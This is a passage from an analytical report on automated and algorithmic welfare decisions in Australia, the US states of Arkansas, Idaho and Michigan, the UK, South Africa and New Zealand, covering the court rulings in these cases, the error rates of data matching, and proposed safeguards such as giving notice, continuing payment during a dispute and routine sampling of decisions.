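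The full number is much larger. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) traces the practice back to at least the early 1990s and estimates that it may have affected 5.5 million debts, held by about 3 million people and worth $4.4 billion. Services Australia checked a sample of 970 debts, and the results suggested that nearly 3.5 million of the 5.5 million (about 63 per cent) were affected. When staff recalculated the sampled debts, the median change was less than $100, and about a third of the debts went up.

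### What the High Court decided, and what Parliament had already done

Chaplin had reported his take-home pay instead of his pre-tax pay, so he had received too much benefit. The dispute was over how to calculate the debt when nobody could say which days he had worked. He argued that income the agency could not assign to a particular fortnight did not count at all. The department no longer defended apportionment and argued that such income should count in the fortnight when he received it. Under that approach, the whole $473.55 for the week in August would count in the later fortnight.

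A Federal Court judge, dissenting in Chaplin's favour, reasoned that a person's entitlement must have a single correct amount that does not "wax and wane" with the evidence an official happens to hold. This is a serious argument, because if the law bases a benefit on when someone worked, a missing timesheet should not change how much they were owed.

In June 2026 the High Court of Australia unanimously rejected it in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), leaving Chaplin's debt at $806.16. The judges read the income test as instructions to an official, who must count income in the earliest fortnight in which they can be satisfied that the person earned, derived or received it. If the evidence shows when Chaplin received the money but not when he earned it, the official uses the date of receipt. The judges noted that the law calls for prompt and cost-efficient administration,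 and that a person should not benefit from failing to report what they should have.

In this case, the agency had payslips showing the amount and date of payment and lacked only a record of which days were worked, so the ruling does not make Robodebt's reasoning valid.

By then the Parliament of Australia had already changed the law for past earnings. Its *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* took effect on 5 December 2025 and covers employment income from July 1991 to 6 December 2020. Past decisions are no longer invalid merely because the agency apportioned income, but the Act expressly excludes Robodebt's averaging from this protection. For new calculations about the same years, officials must count income in the fortnight the person earned it if they can identify that fortnight. If they can't, but know the period the payslip covers, they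 must apportion the income. They count it in the fortnight the person received it only when they know neither. A new calculation of Chaplin's week in August would therefore split his wages into $202.95 and $270.60 again, using the method the courts had found unlawful.

The government had practical reasons for this. About 97 per cent of the potentially affected debts had been repaid, their average age was 19 years, and staff would have had to review each by hand. A full recalculation would also have increased some people's debts. After the Federal Court's ruling in 2025, the Department of Social Services' ministerial statement *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* defended apportionment as a "genuine misinterpretation of the law" that had spared recipients paperwork. The government now offers up to $600 for each eligible debt, according to the department's *Public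 statement income apportionment following High Court decision* (2026).

That may well be more than most people lost. It is still uncomfortable that the state could correct its misreading of the rules by backdating a change to them by 30 years, while Chaplin had to repay the cost of his misreading.

### Care hours in Arkansas

There is a correct answer to which fortnight a wage belongs to, even if the evidence for it is gone, but it is much harder to say what number of hours of care is correct for a disabled person living at home.

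Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and older people with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. It does so through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses used to visit each person, work through a long assessment and then use their own judgement to set the weekly hours. In 2016 the state kept the nurses and the assessment but gave the decision to an algorithm, in three steps:

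1. The nurse records answers to more than 200 questions about the person's health, abilities and treatment.
2. The software uses about 60 of these answers to place the person in one of 23 categories. It looks for certain conditions and treatments, and then at how much help the person needs with everyday tasks.
3. Each category has a fixed number of hours, and the nurse cannot change it.

Colin Lecher described the results in The Verge in 2018. The algorithm cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who represented people in the programme, found an assessment that recorded no "foot problems" for a man with an amputated foot. This was literally true, but a nurse setting the hours herself would have understood that the amputation affected how much care he needed.

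The software also contained plain mistakes. The company that installed it used a version that did not account for diabetes problems. The company also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people incorrect hours, usually too few. These errors came to light only because people sued.

The courts ruled mostly on procedure. A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's letters did not adequately explain why it was cutting people's hours. In the state courts, the claimants in Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood argued that the state had adopted the algorithm without proper public notice. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour in 2017, and in May 2018 a trial judge barred the state from using the algorithm. None of these rulings decided how many hours anyone needed, so they are better evidence that the state introduced the system badly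 than of how often its results were wrong.

### Disability budgets in Idaho

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for their care. In 2011 many of these budgets fell, often by 20 to 30 per cent, though the recipients' needs had not changed. The state at first treated the formula it used to set the budgets as a trade secret. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, obtained it through a federal lawsuit, K.W. v. Armstrong.

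The state had used past records to build a formula that predicted spending on a person's care from their assessed needs. It had first thrown out about two-thirds of the records because they were incomplete or made no sense. This could bias the formula if, for example, people with complicated care were more likely to have messy records. The claimants' experts also found statistical flaws in how the state built the formula from the remaining records. In 2016 the court held that the resulting budgets were arbitrary and violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires the state to follow a fair procedure before taking a benefit away. A settlement covering about 4,000 people then required the state to develop a new method.

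Better data would not have solved the whole problem. Suppose two people give the same answers in the assessment, but one needs $30,000 of care a year and the other $50,000, because only the first has a sister next door who helps at night. A formula fitted to their records gives each $40,000. The average is right, but the second person gets a fifth less than they need. Past spending is also a doubtful measure of need, because it is low for anyone who went without care they needed.

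### A bad rule, bad code, or a rule that needs judgement

These cases call for different repairs. In Johnson's case the software correctly applied a bad rule. A programmer who checked her award against the regulations would have found nothing wrong, and the remedy was to change the regulations. In Arkansas, the program miscoded how the state's method was supposed to count cerebral palsy, so correcting it would give people the hours they were due under that method. That correction would not help the man with the amputated foot, because no fixed list of questions can anticipate everything that matters about a person's care. Where a rule needs judgement, someone who has met the claimant has to be able to change the result.

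Income apportionment is harder to classify. It was a wrong application of the law, although the department describes it as an agency practice rather than a programming error. Even careful programmers would have struggled to code the rule correctly in 2014. The tribunal that heard Chaplin's case, the Federal Court majority, the dissenting judge and the High Court read it in four different ways. Parliament later made the agency's method lawful for past earnings in most of the cases where the agency had used it.

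The agencies commonly defend uniform rules as cheaper to run and more predictable than individual judgement, and this defence has considerable merit. Arkansas argued that its nurses had treated similar people differently, and asking millions of Australians for a record of every shift would have burdened both them and the agency. The defence is fairly strong for apportionment, where the typical error was under $100 and could go in either direction. It is weaker for Universal Credit, because Johnson's employer paid her the same amount every month and the uniform rule itself made her income unpredictable.

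The Court of Appeal took its test for rough rules from a case about lawyers' fees. The judges in that case had accepted a crude measure of the work involved, because a fee that was too low in one case could be offset by a fee that was too high in another. This can even out for a law firm, which has many cases. But someone who needs 56 hours of care and gets 32 isn't helped when the algorithm gives another person too many hours.

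## What happens when a mismatch between records is treated as proof?

Most people on a benefit are entitled to it, so even an accurate match between two agencies' records can flag more correct claims than wrong ones.

Suppose a benefit has 1,000,000 claimants, 5,000 of whom have moved abroad and lost their entitlement. The agency compares its list of claimants with travel records. The match correctly flags 95 per cent of the people who left, or 4,750. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 995,000 who stayed, or 19,900. Only 4,750 of the 24,650 flags, about 19 per cent, are correct.

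In general, if a share p of claimants have left, and the match finds a share d of them and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, then the share of flags that are right is pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f). Better detection barely raises that share here. If the match found all 5,000 people who had left, still only 20 per cent of its flags would be right, whereas cutting the rate of false flags from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would raise the figure to 70 per cent. The share also rises when the fault is more common. If 50,000 people had left, 71 per cent of the original match's flags would be right.

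We know who has left in the example, but a real agency has to find out, and it can't do that if it treats the flag as proof.

### British child benefit and travel records

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families in the United Kingdom, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants generally have to live in the country. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, runs the benefit and may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying people who moved abroad years ago.

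Between August and October 2025, HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 families because Home Office travel records suggested that they had left the country. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, explains that airlines send passengers' details before departure, so the data show who intended to fly, including people who cancelled or missed the flight. The match was meant to find absences of 12 weeks or more, but it used only flights. A family that flew out and came back by ferry appeared never to have returned, as did people from Northern Ireland who flew home to Dublin and drove across the open border.

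Some of the families had not travelled. One woman did not board because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another was in intensive care with sepsis when she was due to fly to Portugal, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

HMRC knew the data were imperfect. One of its directors general told MPs that the data should only start an enquiry, not determine whether someone is eligible. HMRC also told the National Audit Office that its staff, not a computer, made each decision to suspend. If so, these were not automated decisions in the strict sense. But HMRC suspended payment as soon as it opened an enquiry, before it had asked the family anything.

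The letter gave people a month to prove that they lived in the UK. HMRC asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. For trips to most European countries, it sent a 14-page form with 73 questions. Someone who had never boarded the plane could not produce a return ticket and had to show in some other way that they had not travelled.

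HMRC already held better evidence for many of these families. In its pilot, it had used an initial check of payroll records, which it then dropped. When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check at the end of October, it restored 5,327 payments.

### How many of the families were entitled?

Press reports often give 17,048 as the number of families whose payments were wrongly stopped. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, gave MPs that figure in evidence on 13 January 2026, recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). HMRC has since revised it. A September letter from Marks (2026) to the committee gives the latest count and restates the December figures.

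| Date of the count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as given in January | 17,048 | 1,109 | about 5,600 |
| End of December 2025, as restated | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

On the latest figures, about 61 per cent of the families were entitled to the money and 39 per cent were not. The early figures made the match look much worse than it was, partly because entitled families had a strong reason to reply quickly. In the restated December figures, only 8 per cent of closed cases had ended with the family found ineligible, but by February that share had risen to 41 per cent.

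Most of the ineligible findings therefore came after months of waiting, and HMRC ended payments to people who did not respond. Marks had told MPs in January that HMRC deemed these people to have left the country. His table does not separate them from people whose absence HMRC confirmed by other means, so an unknown share of the 9,300 is based on a failure to respond. That failure is better evidence here than it was in Robodebt, because a parent who is still in Britain will probably notice that the money has stopped and call, but it is not conclusive. About 14 per cent of the ineligible findings in the pilot were overturned on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

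There may also be mistakes in the other direction, with some of the 14,400 wrongly counted as eligible. From October, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence. The true share of correct flags could be somewhat above or below 39 per cent. Either way, it is about twice the share in the invented example, and HMRC still stopped more correct payments than wrong ones.

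The results were far worse in Northern Ireland, where HMRC opened 826 enquiries and found 744 families (90 per cent) eligible. HMRC now excludes people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland from the checks. It initially excluded other travellers from Northern Ireland too, but reinstated them because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to that in the rest of the UK. The high error rate therefore seems to have come from travel to Ireland, which the records did not cover, and an overall accuracy figure would have hidden this.

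### South African grants and bank deposits

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, and a person must receive less than R625 a month to qualify. The government introduced it in May 2020 as emergency help during the pandemic, and estimated its target group at about 18.3 million people. allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold* reports that the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants' bank accounts every month. SASSA also searches government databases for other income.

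When the bank record shows that money arrived in an account, SASSA takes this to mean that the person has income. The record may be accurate, but the money may be a loan, help from a relative, or cash held for someone who has no account. An opinion piece in Daily Maverick, by staff of a legal centre that took part in the case, adds payments from stokvels (informal savings clubs). One applicant's neighbours paid donations for her mother's burial into her account. SASSA then refused her the grant and gave her no chance to explain the money, according to Elitsha's *Monumental judgement widens access to SRD grant*.

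Better data would have prevented many of HMRC's false flags, but it would not have helped this applicant. Even with a complete and correct list of her deposits, SASSA could have reached the wrong result, because the list did not show what the money was for.

She also had almost no way to correct the mistake. Regulations from April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the automated result final. Appeals were also online, and applicants could not rely on new information in them, so she could not use the funeral bill, the obvious evidence in her case.

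Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations, and Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour on 24 January 2025. According to the law firm Fasken's summary, *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), he struck down the online-only applications, the income limit, the value of the grant, the definitions of "income" and "financial support", the database checks, and the bar on new evidence in appeals. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley reads the case as requiring the state to monitor automated decisions for compliance with the constitution, not as making them unlawful in themselves.

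Gaffley also reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and attributes the drop to the new digital process. This explanation is probably too simple, because the government had also lowered the income limit, which would have excluded people even if SASSA had interpreted every deposit correctly. The campaigners challenged the lower limit as well.

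Twala gave the state permission to appeal his whole judgment because the case affects almost 30 per cent of the population. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment (Roberts, 2026). According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the judges questioned whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough for people without phones, internet access or digital skills.

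The government warned the court that expanding the grant as Twala had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. That cost is a serious objection to the order as a whole, but a weak objection to letting people explain their deposits. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people in the original target group would cost about R81 billion a year, so the government's estimate must also include a larger grant, many more recipients, or both.

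### Michigan and the finding of fraud

HMRC and SASSA used a record to decide whether someone qualified. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further and used discrepancies to decide that people had been dishonest.

In October 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It compared what claimants and their employers had reported about pay and reasons for leaving. A discrepancy could mean that the claimant had lied, but it could also mean that the employer had made a mistake, that the two had described a dismissal differently, or that the wages were for weeks before the claim. Claimants' lawyers said that MiDAS also spread a quarter's wages over all the weeks in the quarter, which would produce false discrepancies, as Robodebt's averaging did.

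When the records disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using after their benefits ended. The claimant had ten days to reply. If they didn't, or if the software classified their answer as inadequate, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the case.

Fraud requires intent, and a discrepancy or an unread message is weak evidence of intent. Even so, the agency could demand repayment of the benefit, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest at 12 per cent a year. Someone accused of taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest, and the agency could collect the debt from wages and tax refunds.

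In a first review of its own decisions, the state agency concluded that 20,965 of the 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made automatically, or 93 per cent, were wrong. A fuller review in 2017 covered 40,195 automatic findings from October 2013 to August 2015, and the agency overturned about 85 per cent of them. It also overturned about 44 per cent of another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between the two rates does not measure how much they helped. Some of the people the agency cleared of fraud may still have received too much benefit by mistake.

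By 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million. People whose money it had taken also sued for damages in a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claiming that it had denied them a fair procedure. The state argued that they could not sue it for damages over breaches of its constitution, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could. That October the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

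### Using a mismatch as a reason to ask

Some matches come close to proof. When a teenager claims Universal Credit in their own right, the parent's child benefit should end, and the Department for Work and Pensions tells HMRC about the claim. In a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the government calls this match "approaching 100% effective" because the data are clear evidence of an award rather than a sign that there might be one. HMRC had used it to end about 3,000 child benefit awards in two years. The match works because the recorded event is what ends the entitlement, whereas a missing return flight is only a sign that someone may have moved.

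If a record is only a sign that someone may not be entitled, the agency can use it to choose whom to ask, and keep paying them until it has an answer. In the invented example, the match flagged 24,650 people. The agency first checks payroll records it already holds, which clear half of the 19,900 who never left. It then writes to the remaining 14,700 and asks whether they made the journey. Suppose that 90 per cent of those still entitled send good evidence, and that nobody who has left passes either check. This leaves 5,745 people, of whom 4,750, or 83 per cent, have left.

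The agency has not yet stopped any correct payments. But 995 of the remaining people are entitled and have not replied, perhaps because the letter never arrived or they are ill. If the agency took their silence as proof, they would lose the money. It could instead telephone them or, where the law allows, ask the child's school directly, as Australian officers used to ask employers before Robodebt.

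HMRC adopted a similar process in March 2026. It checks payroll records first, uses ferry and rail data as well as flight data, and gives people a month to respond before it suspends payments. If they don't respond, they have another month before it makes a final decision. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four.

By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and Marks says almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. This is encouraging but early, since more than 80 per cent of the cases were still open. The payroll check also misses people who are self-employed or living on benefits, who make up most of the cases, according to The Detail. Those families still depend on receiving the letter and being able to answer it. One adviser HMRC consulted suggested asking people outright whether they had travelled at all.

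A new applicant has no payment to continue, so the equivalent safeguard is for SASSA to ask what a deposit was before refusing the grant, and to accept evidence about it on appeal. With millions of applicants and a grant of R370, SASSA could not investigate every deposit closely, but it could accept a plausible explanation for a single payment and examine monthly deposits more carefully.

### The money that agencies are trying to protect

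HMRC lost an estimated £270 million, or 2 per cent of child benefit spending, to error and fraud in 2025-26. The Department for Work and Pensions overpaid £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024-25, or 3.3 per cent, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. The committee, which examines public spending for Parliament, thinks the department's plan to reach 2.8 per cent by 2028-29 is not ambitious enough. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) reports the committee's complaint that public bodies are failing to adopt new analytical tools while fraud and error cost taxpayers between £55 billion and £81 billion a year.

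Agencies have reason to worry that asking first will cost money, because a person who has moved abroad can ignore the letter, collect another month's benefit and be hard to pursue afterwards. An internal HMRC paper from November 2025, obtained by The Detail, defended immediate suspension on the grounds that it protected public funds and prompted people to get in touch. It probably did both, but about three in five of the families it prompted were entitled to the payments that had been stopped.

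Paying the 9,300 ineligible families for another five weeks while HMRC waited for answers would have cost roughly £2.1 million, at about £225 each, the amount for a family with two children. HMRC could have tried to recover that money, and the 14,400 eligible families would have kept their income while they answered. The cost equals 3.5 per cent of the £60 million that HMRC estimates as gross savings from the first 23,794 cases. Those savings work out at about £6,450 per ineligible family, or nearly three years of benefit for a family with two children, so the estimate presumably counts payments that would have continued for a long time.

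This estimate leaves out the staff who read the evidence and answer calls, but stopping payments first creates that work too. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the first round of cases. Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government forecast in 2024. He does not say how much of the shortfall comes from giving people time to reply rather than from the pause and the smaller number of cases.

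HMRC also had a reasonable argument for matching data. The alternative it considered was to ask every family to confirm its eligibility regularly, which would burden 6.9 million claimants to find a small number who had left. Using matches only to decide which families to question spares most of them from being asked at all.

Matching could also find people who receive too little. The Public Accounts Committee reports that claimants missed out on about £3.7 billion in 2024-25 because they had not told the Department for Work and Pensions about a change, such as a worsening disability. The department's newest powers, available since December 2025, instead let it require banks to provide information that helps it verify whether claimants are entitled to their benefits. British officials will now have to decide, as SASSA did, what the money in an account shows about its holder.

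## Why did the errors go on for so long?

HMRC began changing its travel checks about three months after it stopped the first families' child benefit, whereas the Australian government used Robodebt's averaging for more than four years. An automated system repeats its mistakes every week until someone stops it:

wrong decisions = cases a week × error rate × weeks until stopped

Suppose a system decides 20,000 cases a week and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which is 400 a week. The system will have made 4,000 wrong decisions if the agency stops it after 10 weeks, but only 1,600 if the agency stops it after 4. Halving the error rate but still taking 10 weeks would leave 2,000, so in this example stopping the system six weeks earlier prevents more errors.

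How long a faulty system runs depends on how long people take to find the fault and then to act on it. Robodebt's delay was mostly a failure to act, since government lawyers had identified the central defect in 2014. In another Australian scheme, it took well over a year to find the fault and most of another year to act.

### A choice that officials never made

Australia requires many unemployed people to apply for jobs and attend appointments in return for their benefits. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018 and run largely by software, penalises those who don't. Contracted employment companies, known as providers, set most of the tasks and record failures as demerits. After five demerits, Services Australia interviews the person, and if it thinks they can meet the requirements, they enter the Penalty Zone. There, a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's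 payment and a second costs two. A third cancels the benefit, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law said that an official "must" cancel the benefit at that point. Parliament then changed the word to "may", so that officials could spare someone who, for example, missed a morning appointment but came later the same day. An official now had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was the right response. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that officials went on deciding only whether there was an excuse. When an official recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the benefit immediately, so nobody made the second decision that the law now required.

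Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, this led to 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. The number of people sometimes appears as 9,642, which is 964 followed by the footnote number 2. That misreading probably explains IDM's headline, *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*.

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46 per cent of the people affected were First Nations people, who made up about 16 per cent of those using the employment service. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

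An unlawful cancellation could still be the outcome an officer would have chosen. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the framework, later reviewed the cases and decided to compensate only people who would have kept their benefit if an officer had properly considered whether to cancel it. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, about two-thirds of the total, at an average of roughly A$1,440. The share who would have kept their benefit may be higher, because people whom DEWR turned down had to find evidence from up to three years earlier to overturn that decision. The Ombudsman considered this unfair, since the mistake was the government's.

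### Why the checks missed it

DEWR had sent Services Australia a draft of the amendment in April 2021. DEWR explained that the word "may" would make the law more flexible, but that it did not want to change how anything worked. Services Australia replied that it was "critically important" to meet and discuss the change. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it understood the change would not affect Services Australia's work, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

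Inside DEWR, the policy team and the lawyers did not check with each other. The policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the software cancelled benefits, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording required. The lawyers later said that the amendment was never designed to support automated decisions.

After that, quality assurance was unlikely to find the fault. Before each release, DEWR tested whether its software followed the business rules, the written instructions programmers work from. Nobody had changed those rules, so software that cancelled benefits automatically could pass. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that the law did not support, and a team that investigated serious harm to individual customers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought neither was likely to have caught the problem, because the agency already assumed the automatic cancellations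 were lawful.

Routine checks did catch other faults. In February 2024 they found that the software had wrongly penalised 73 people after repairs to two earlier errors. The software was not releasing people from the Penalty Zone when it should have, and comparing its behaviour with the business rules could reveal that. The unlawful cancellations followed the business rules exactly, so the same comparison could not reveal them. Checking more files would not have helped, because every file had the same defect. An auditor could have found it by comparing the file for a single cancellation with the amended law.

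### Ten months from discovery to pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue warned it that the cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on the question, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on 4 July.

The 985 cancellations averaged about eight a week. If they came at a steady rate, roughly 350 happened after the lawyers' warning, and more than 100 after the draft advice. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but he was sure it should have acted soon after March. In his view, DEWR had passed the risk to job seekers.

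The case for stopping in September looks stronger when the possible harms are compared. If DEWR had paused cancellations and the lawyers had then advised that the cancellations were lawful, it would have paid about A$12,000 a week in benefits that it could have withheld, or around A$500,000 by July. That is a small sum for a national government, while four weeks without income could leave a job seeker unable to pay rent. Few people would have known about a pause, so DEWR would have had little reason to worry that job seekers would stop meeting their obligations because they no longer feared losing their benefit. Services Australia was still sending cancellation warnings in February 2025, seven months after the actual pause began.

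Another 45 people lost their benefits automatically after DEWR's secretary had decided to pause cancellations. Their benefits were cancelled under a different section of the law, which covers people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. DEWR paused cancellations under that section in September 2024. Many more people may have lost money under it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites a Guardian analysis that counted more than 300,000 people with illegally cancelled payments, but his own investigation did not cover them.

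DEWR could be even slower when it had no legal question to settle. In April 2020, its IT staff found an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, but the repairs came only in August and September 2023. That error and a similar one affected 1,165 people.

The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the software in 2025 and could give no assurance that its decisions were sound. By then DEWR had also paused payment reductions. In the *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (August 2025), DEWR's secretary promised not to resume either penalty until the department could clearly show that its process was lawful.

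### The protections that Parliament asked for

The 2022 amendments also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of legal rules covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility for job seekers who use digital services. DEWR wrote a draft and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt royal commission recommended government-wide rules on automated decisions, DEWR put the draft aside to wait for them, which delayed the protections.

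More than three years after Parliament's instruction, the framework still did not exist. DEWR understandably wanted consistent rules, but as the Ombudsman pointed out, it could have made the framework and amended it later. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reported that DEWR had agreed to make the framework.

The framework alone might not have caught the unlawful cancellations. It called for quality assurance, which DEWR already had, but DEWR's checks compared the software with outdated rules. The duty to make decisions reasonably transparent would probably have helped more. If each letter had explained why the officer chose to cancel, someone would have had to write down a reason and might have noticed that there wasn't one.

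### Why appeals raise the alarm late

Only about 400 of the 794,000 Robodebts, or one in 2,000, reached external review, in which a tribunal outside the department looks at the case. An agency might wrongly conclude from so few reviews that its system isn't making serious mistakes.

At the same rate, the system in the opening example would lead to one external review for every 2,000 wrong decisions, or one every five weeks. A weekly random sample would work much faster. If staff checked 100 of the 20,000 decisions each week, the first week's sample would have about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one wrong decision.

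People appeal only if they suspect a mistake, and to suspect one in the Targeted Compliance Framework, they would have needed to know that one word of the law had changed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Services Australia's letters did not explain its penalties well enough. People who are ill or homeless are also less likely to appeal, so a low number of appeals may mean only that the system is harming people who can't easily complain.

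Even a successful appeal may correct only one case, as the department had hoped when it reduced Masterton's Robodebt to zero. Carney concludes that Australia's reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate routes for individual grievances but neglected harm caused by the system as a whole. Court cases did finally end Robodebt's averaging, so appeals are worth having, but they are a poor way to find out that something is wrong.

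### New Zealand's suspended payments

In March 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) began yearly benefit reviews, which apply to about 330,000 people. That September, MSD admitted in *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) that it had suspended the payments of people who had done everything it asked. It found two main causes.

One cause was a gap in the law. The ministry never intended the reviews to affect the Winter Energy Payment, a heating supplement, for people on a state or veteran's pension, but the legislation did not exclude them. The software applied the law as written and suspended the payment for 16,270 pensioners. The ministry first counted 14,862, then found two groups it had missed.

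According to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*, an account of the full review, an employee asked about the suspensions on 30 April, two days after the payments began. More questions came from staff, recipients and MPs' offices over the next three months. The ministry dealt with them one at a time and kept replying that the system was working as intended. The system was following the legislation, but not the policy. Senior leaders did not learn of the full problem until 13 August, 15 weeks after the first question. If the suspensions came at a steady rate, stopping them after four weeks would have spared nearly 12,000 people.

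The other cause was a backlog. The ministry had expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80 per cent did. Only 46 per cent of the forms came in online, and staff had to process the paper ones by hand. A software patch then disrupted the emails that told people they had a new message from the ministry, which led to more calls.

The ministry suspended payments to people whose forms it had not finished processing by the deadline. This affected 2,460 people on main benefits, who received average arrears of NZ$390, and 11,990 people on supplementary assistance, such as help with housing costs, who received an average of NZ$140. Some people are in both groups, and some had their payments restored before the next payday and lost nothing.

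Automation was only part of the cause. People also left a clause out of the law and underestimated the work. However, under the plan in MSD's *Appendix 1*, staff process any change that a person reports, while the computer stops payment automatically if the person doesn't respond. The computer seems to have treated a form waiting in the queue much like one that had never arrived. If staff had had to confirm each suspension, the same backlog would have left people on their old rate. Some would have received too much or too little for a few weeks, but they would still have had an income.

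The problem may also be older than the new law. In a May 2025 information request on FYI, *Benefit review dates and suspended support when forms returned on time*, a member of the public asked why people were losing support after returning their review forms before the deadline. One person's claim doesn't show how common this was, but it should have prompted the ministry to check before it made reviews compulsory for so many people.

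The ministry could not easily count the people affected by the backlog, and staff had to go through 51,000 files individually. Crimp (2026) reported in *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon apologised for the suspensions but stood by his earlier statement to Parliament that they had not happened, saying it was correct at the time. A weekly count of suspended payments for which the ministry already held a form would have shown the problem developing.

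### Six safeguards

Most of the following safeguards reduce how long a system keeps making the same mistake. Giving people notice and continuing their payments also limit the harm a mistake does to them.

1. Notice before effect. The agency explains what it intends to do and gives the person time to answer. The Ombudsman recommended that job seekers in the Penalty Zone should ideally have five days to get back in touch or give a reason before a suspension. Asking can bring out facts that are missing from the file. In one three-month period, 61 per cent of Services Australia's findings that someone could not meet their obligations depended on newly disclosed information. The agency also has to make sure that its notices arrive, as New Zealand's missing emails showed.

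2. Payment during a dispute. The agency keeps paying until someone has considered the person's answer. A rule against stopping any payment while a returned form is unread would have prevented New Zealand's backlog suspensions. It would also have caused some overpayments, which the ministry could have recovered gradually.

3. An owner for each legal change. Before a new law takes effect, one named official confirms in writing that the software and the staff instructions match it. The Ombudsman recommended a short guide to who is responsible for what when agencies draft legislation. That would help, but DEWR and Services Australia did discuss the change and still missed its effect. An official who had to sign a statement about the word "may" would have had more reason to ask what happened after an officer recorded a failure.

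4. Routine sampling of outcomes. Each week, people outside the team that runs the system take a random set of decisions and check them against the law and the evidence. They should include favourable decisions, since a sample of penalties alone will not find people who were paid too little. The agency also needs someone who asks whether the law itself is producing the intended result. A purely legal check would have approved New Zealand's suspension of the heating supplement.

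5. Complaints that reach the designers. Staff group complaints by the rule that caused them, and a set number about the same rule triggers an investigation. The people who wrote the policy and the people who maintain the software both have to see the results. In New Zealand, the answer that the system was "working as intended" came from comparing it with the legislation. Someone who knew the policy could have said that nobody intended pensioners to lose the payment.

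6. Authority to halt. A named person can suspend adverse decisions quickly, and the agency decides beforehand what evidence is enough. DEWR's secretary had the power to stop the cancellations but took ten months to use it, so a deadline for deciding matters as well. False alarms are fairly cheap if halting means that people continue to be paid. Someone outside the programme should have this power too, because the departments that could have stopped Robodebt were also the ones that had promised the savings.

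## Can a person checking the machine catch its mistakes?

Even when a person helps make a decision, mistakes can go unnoticed. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, had to overturn many fraud findings that its own staff had helped to make.

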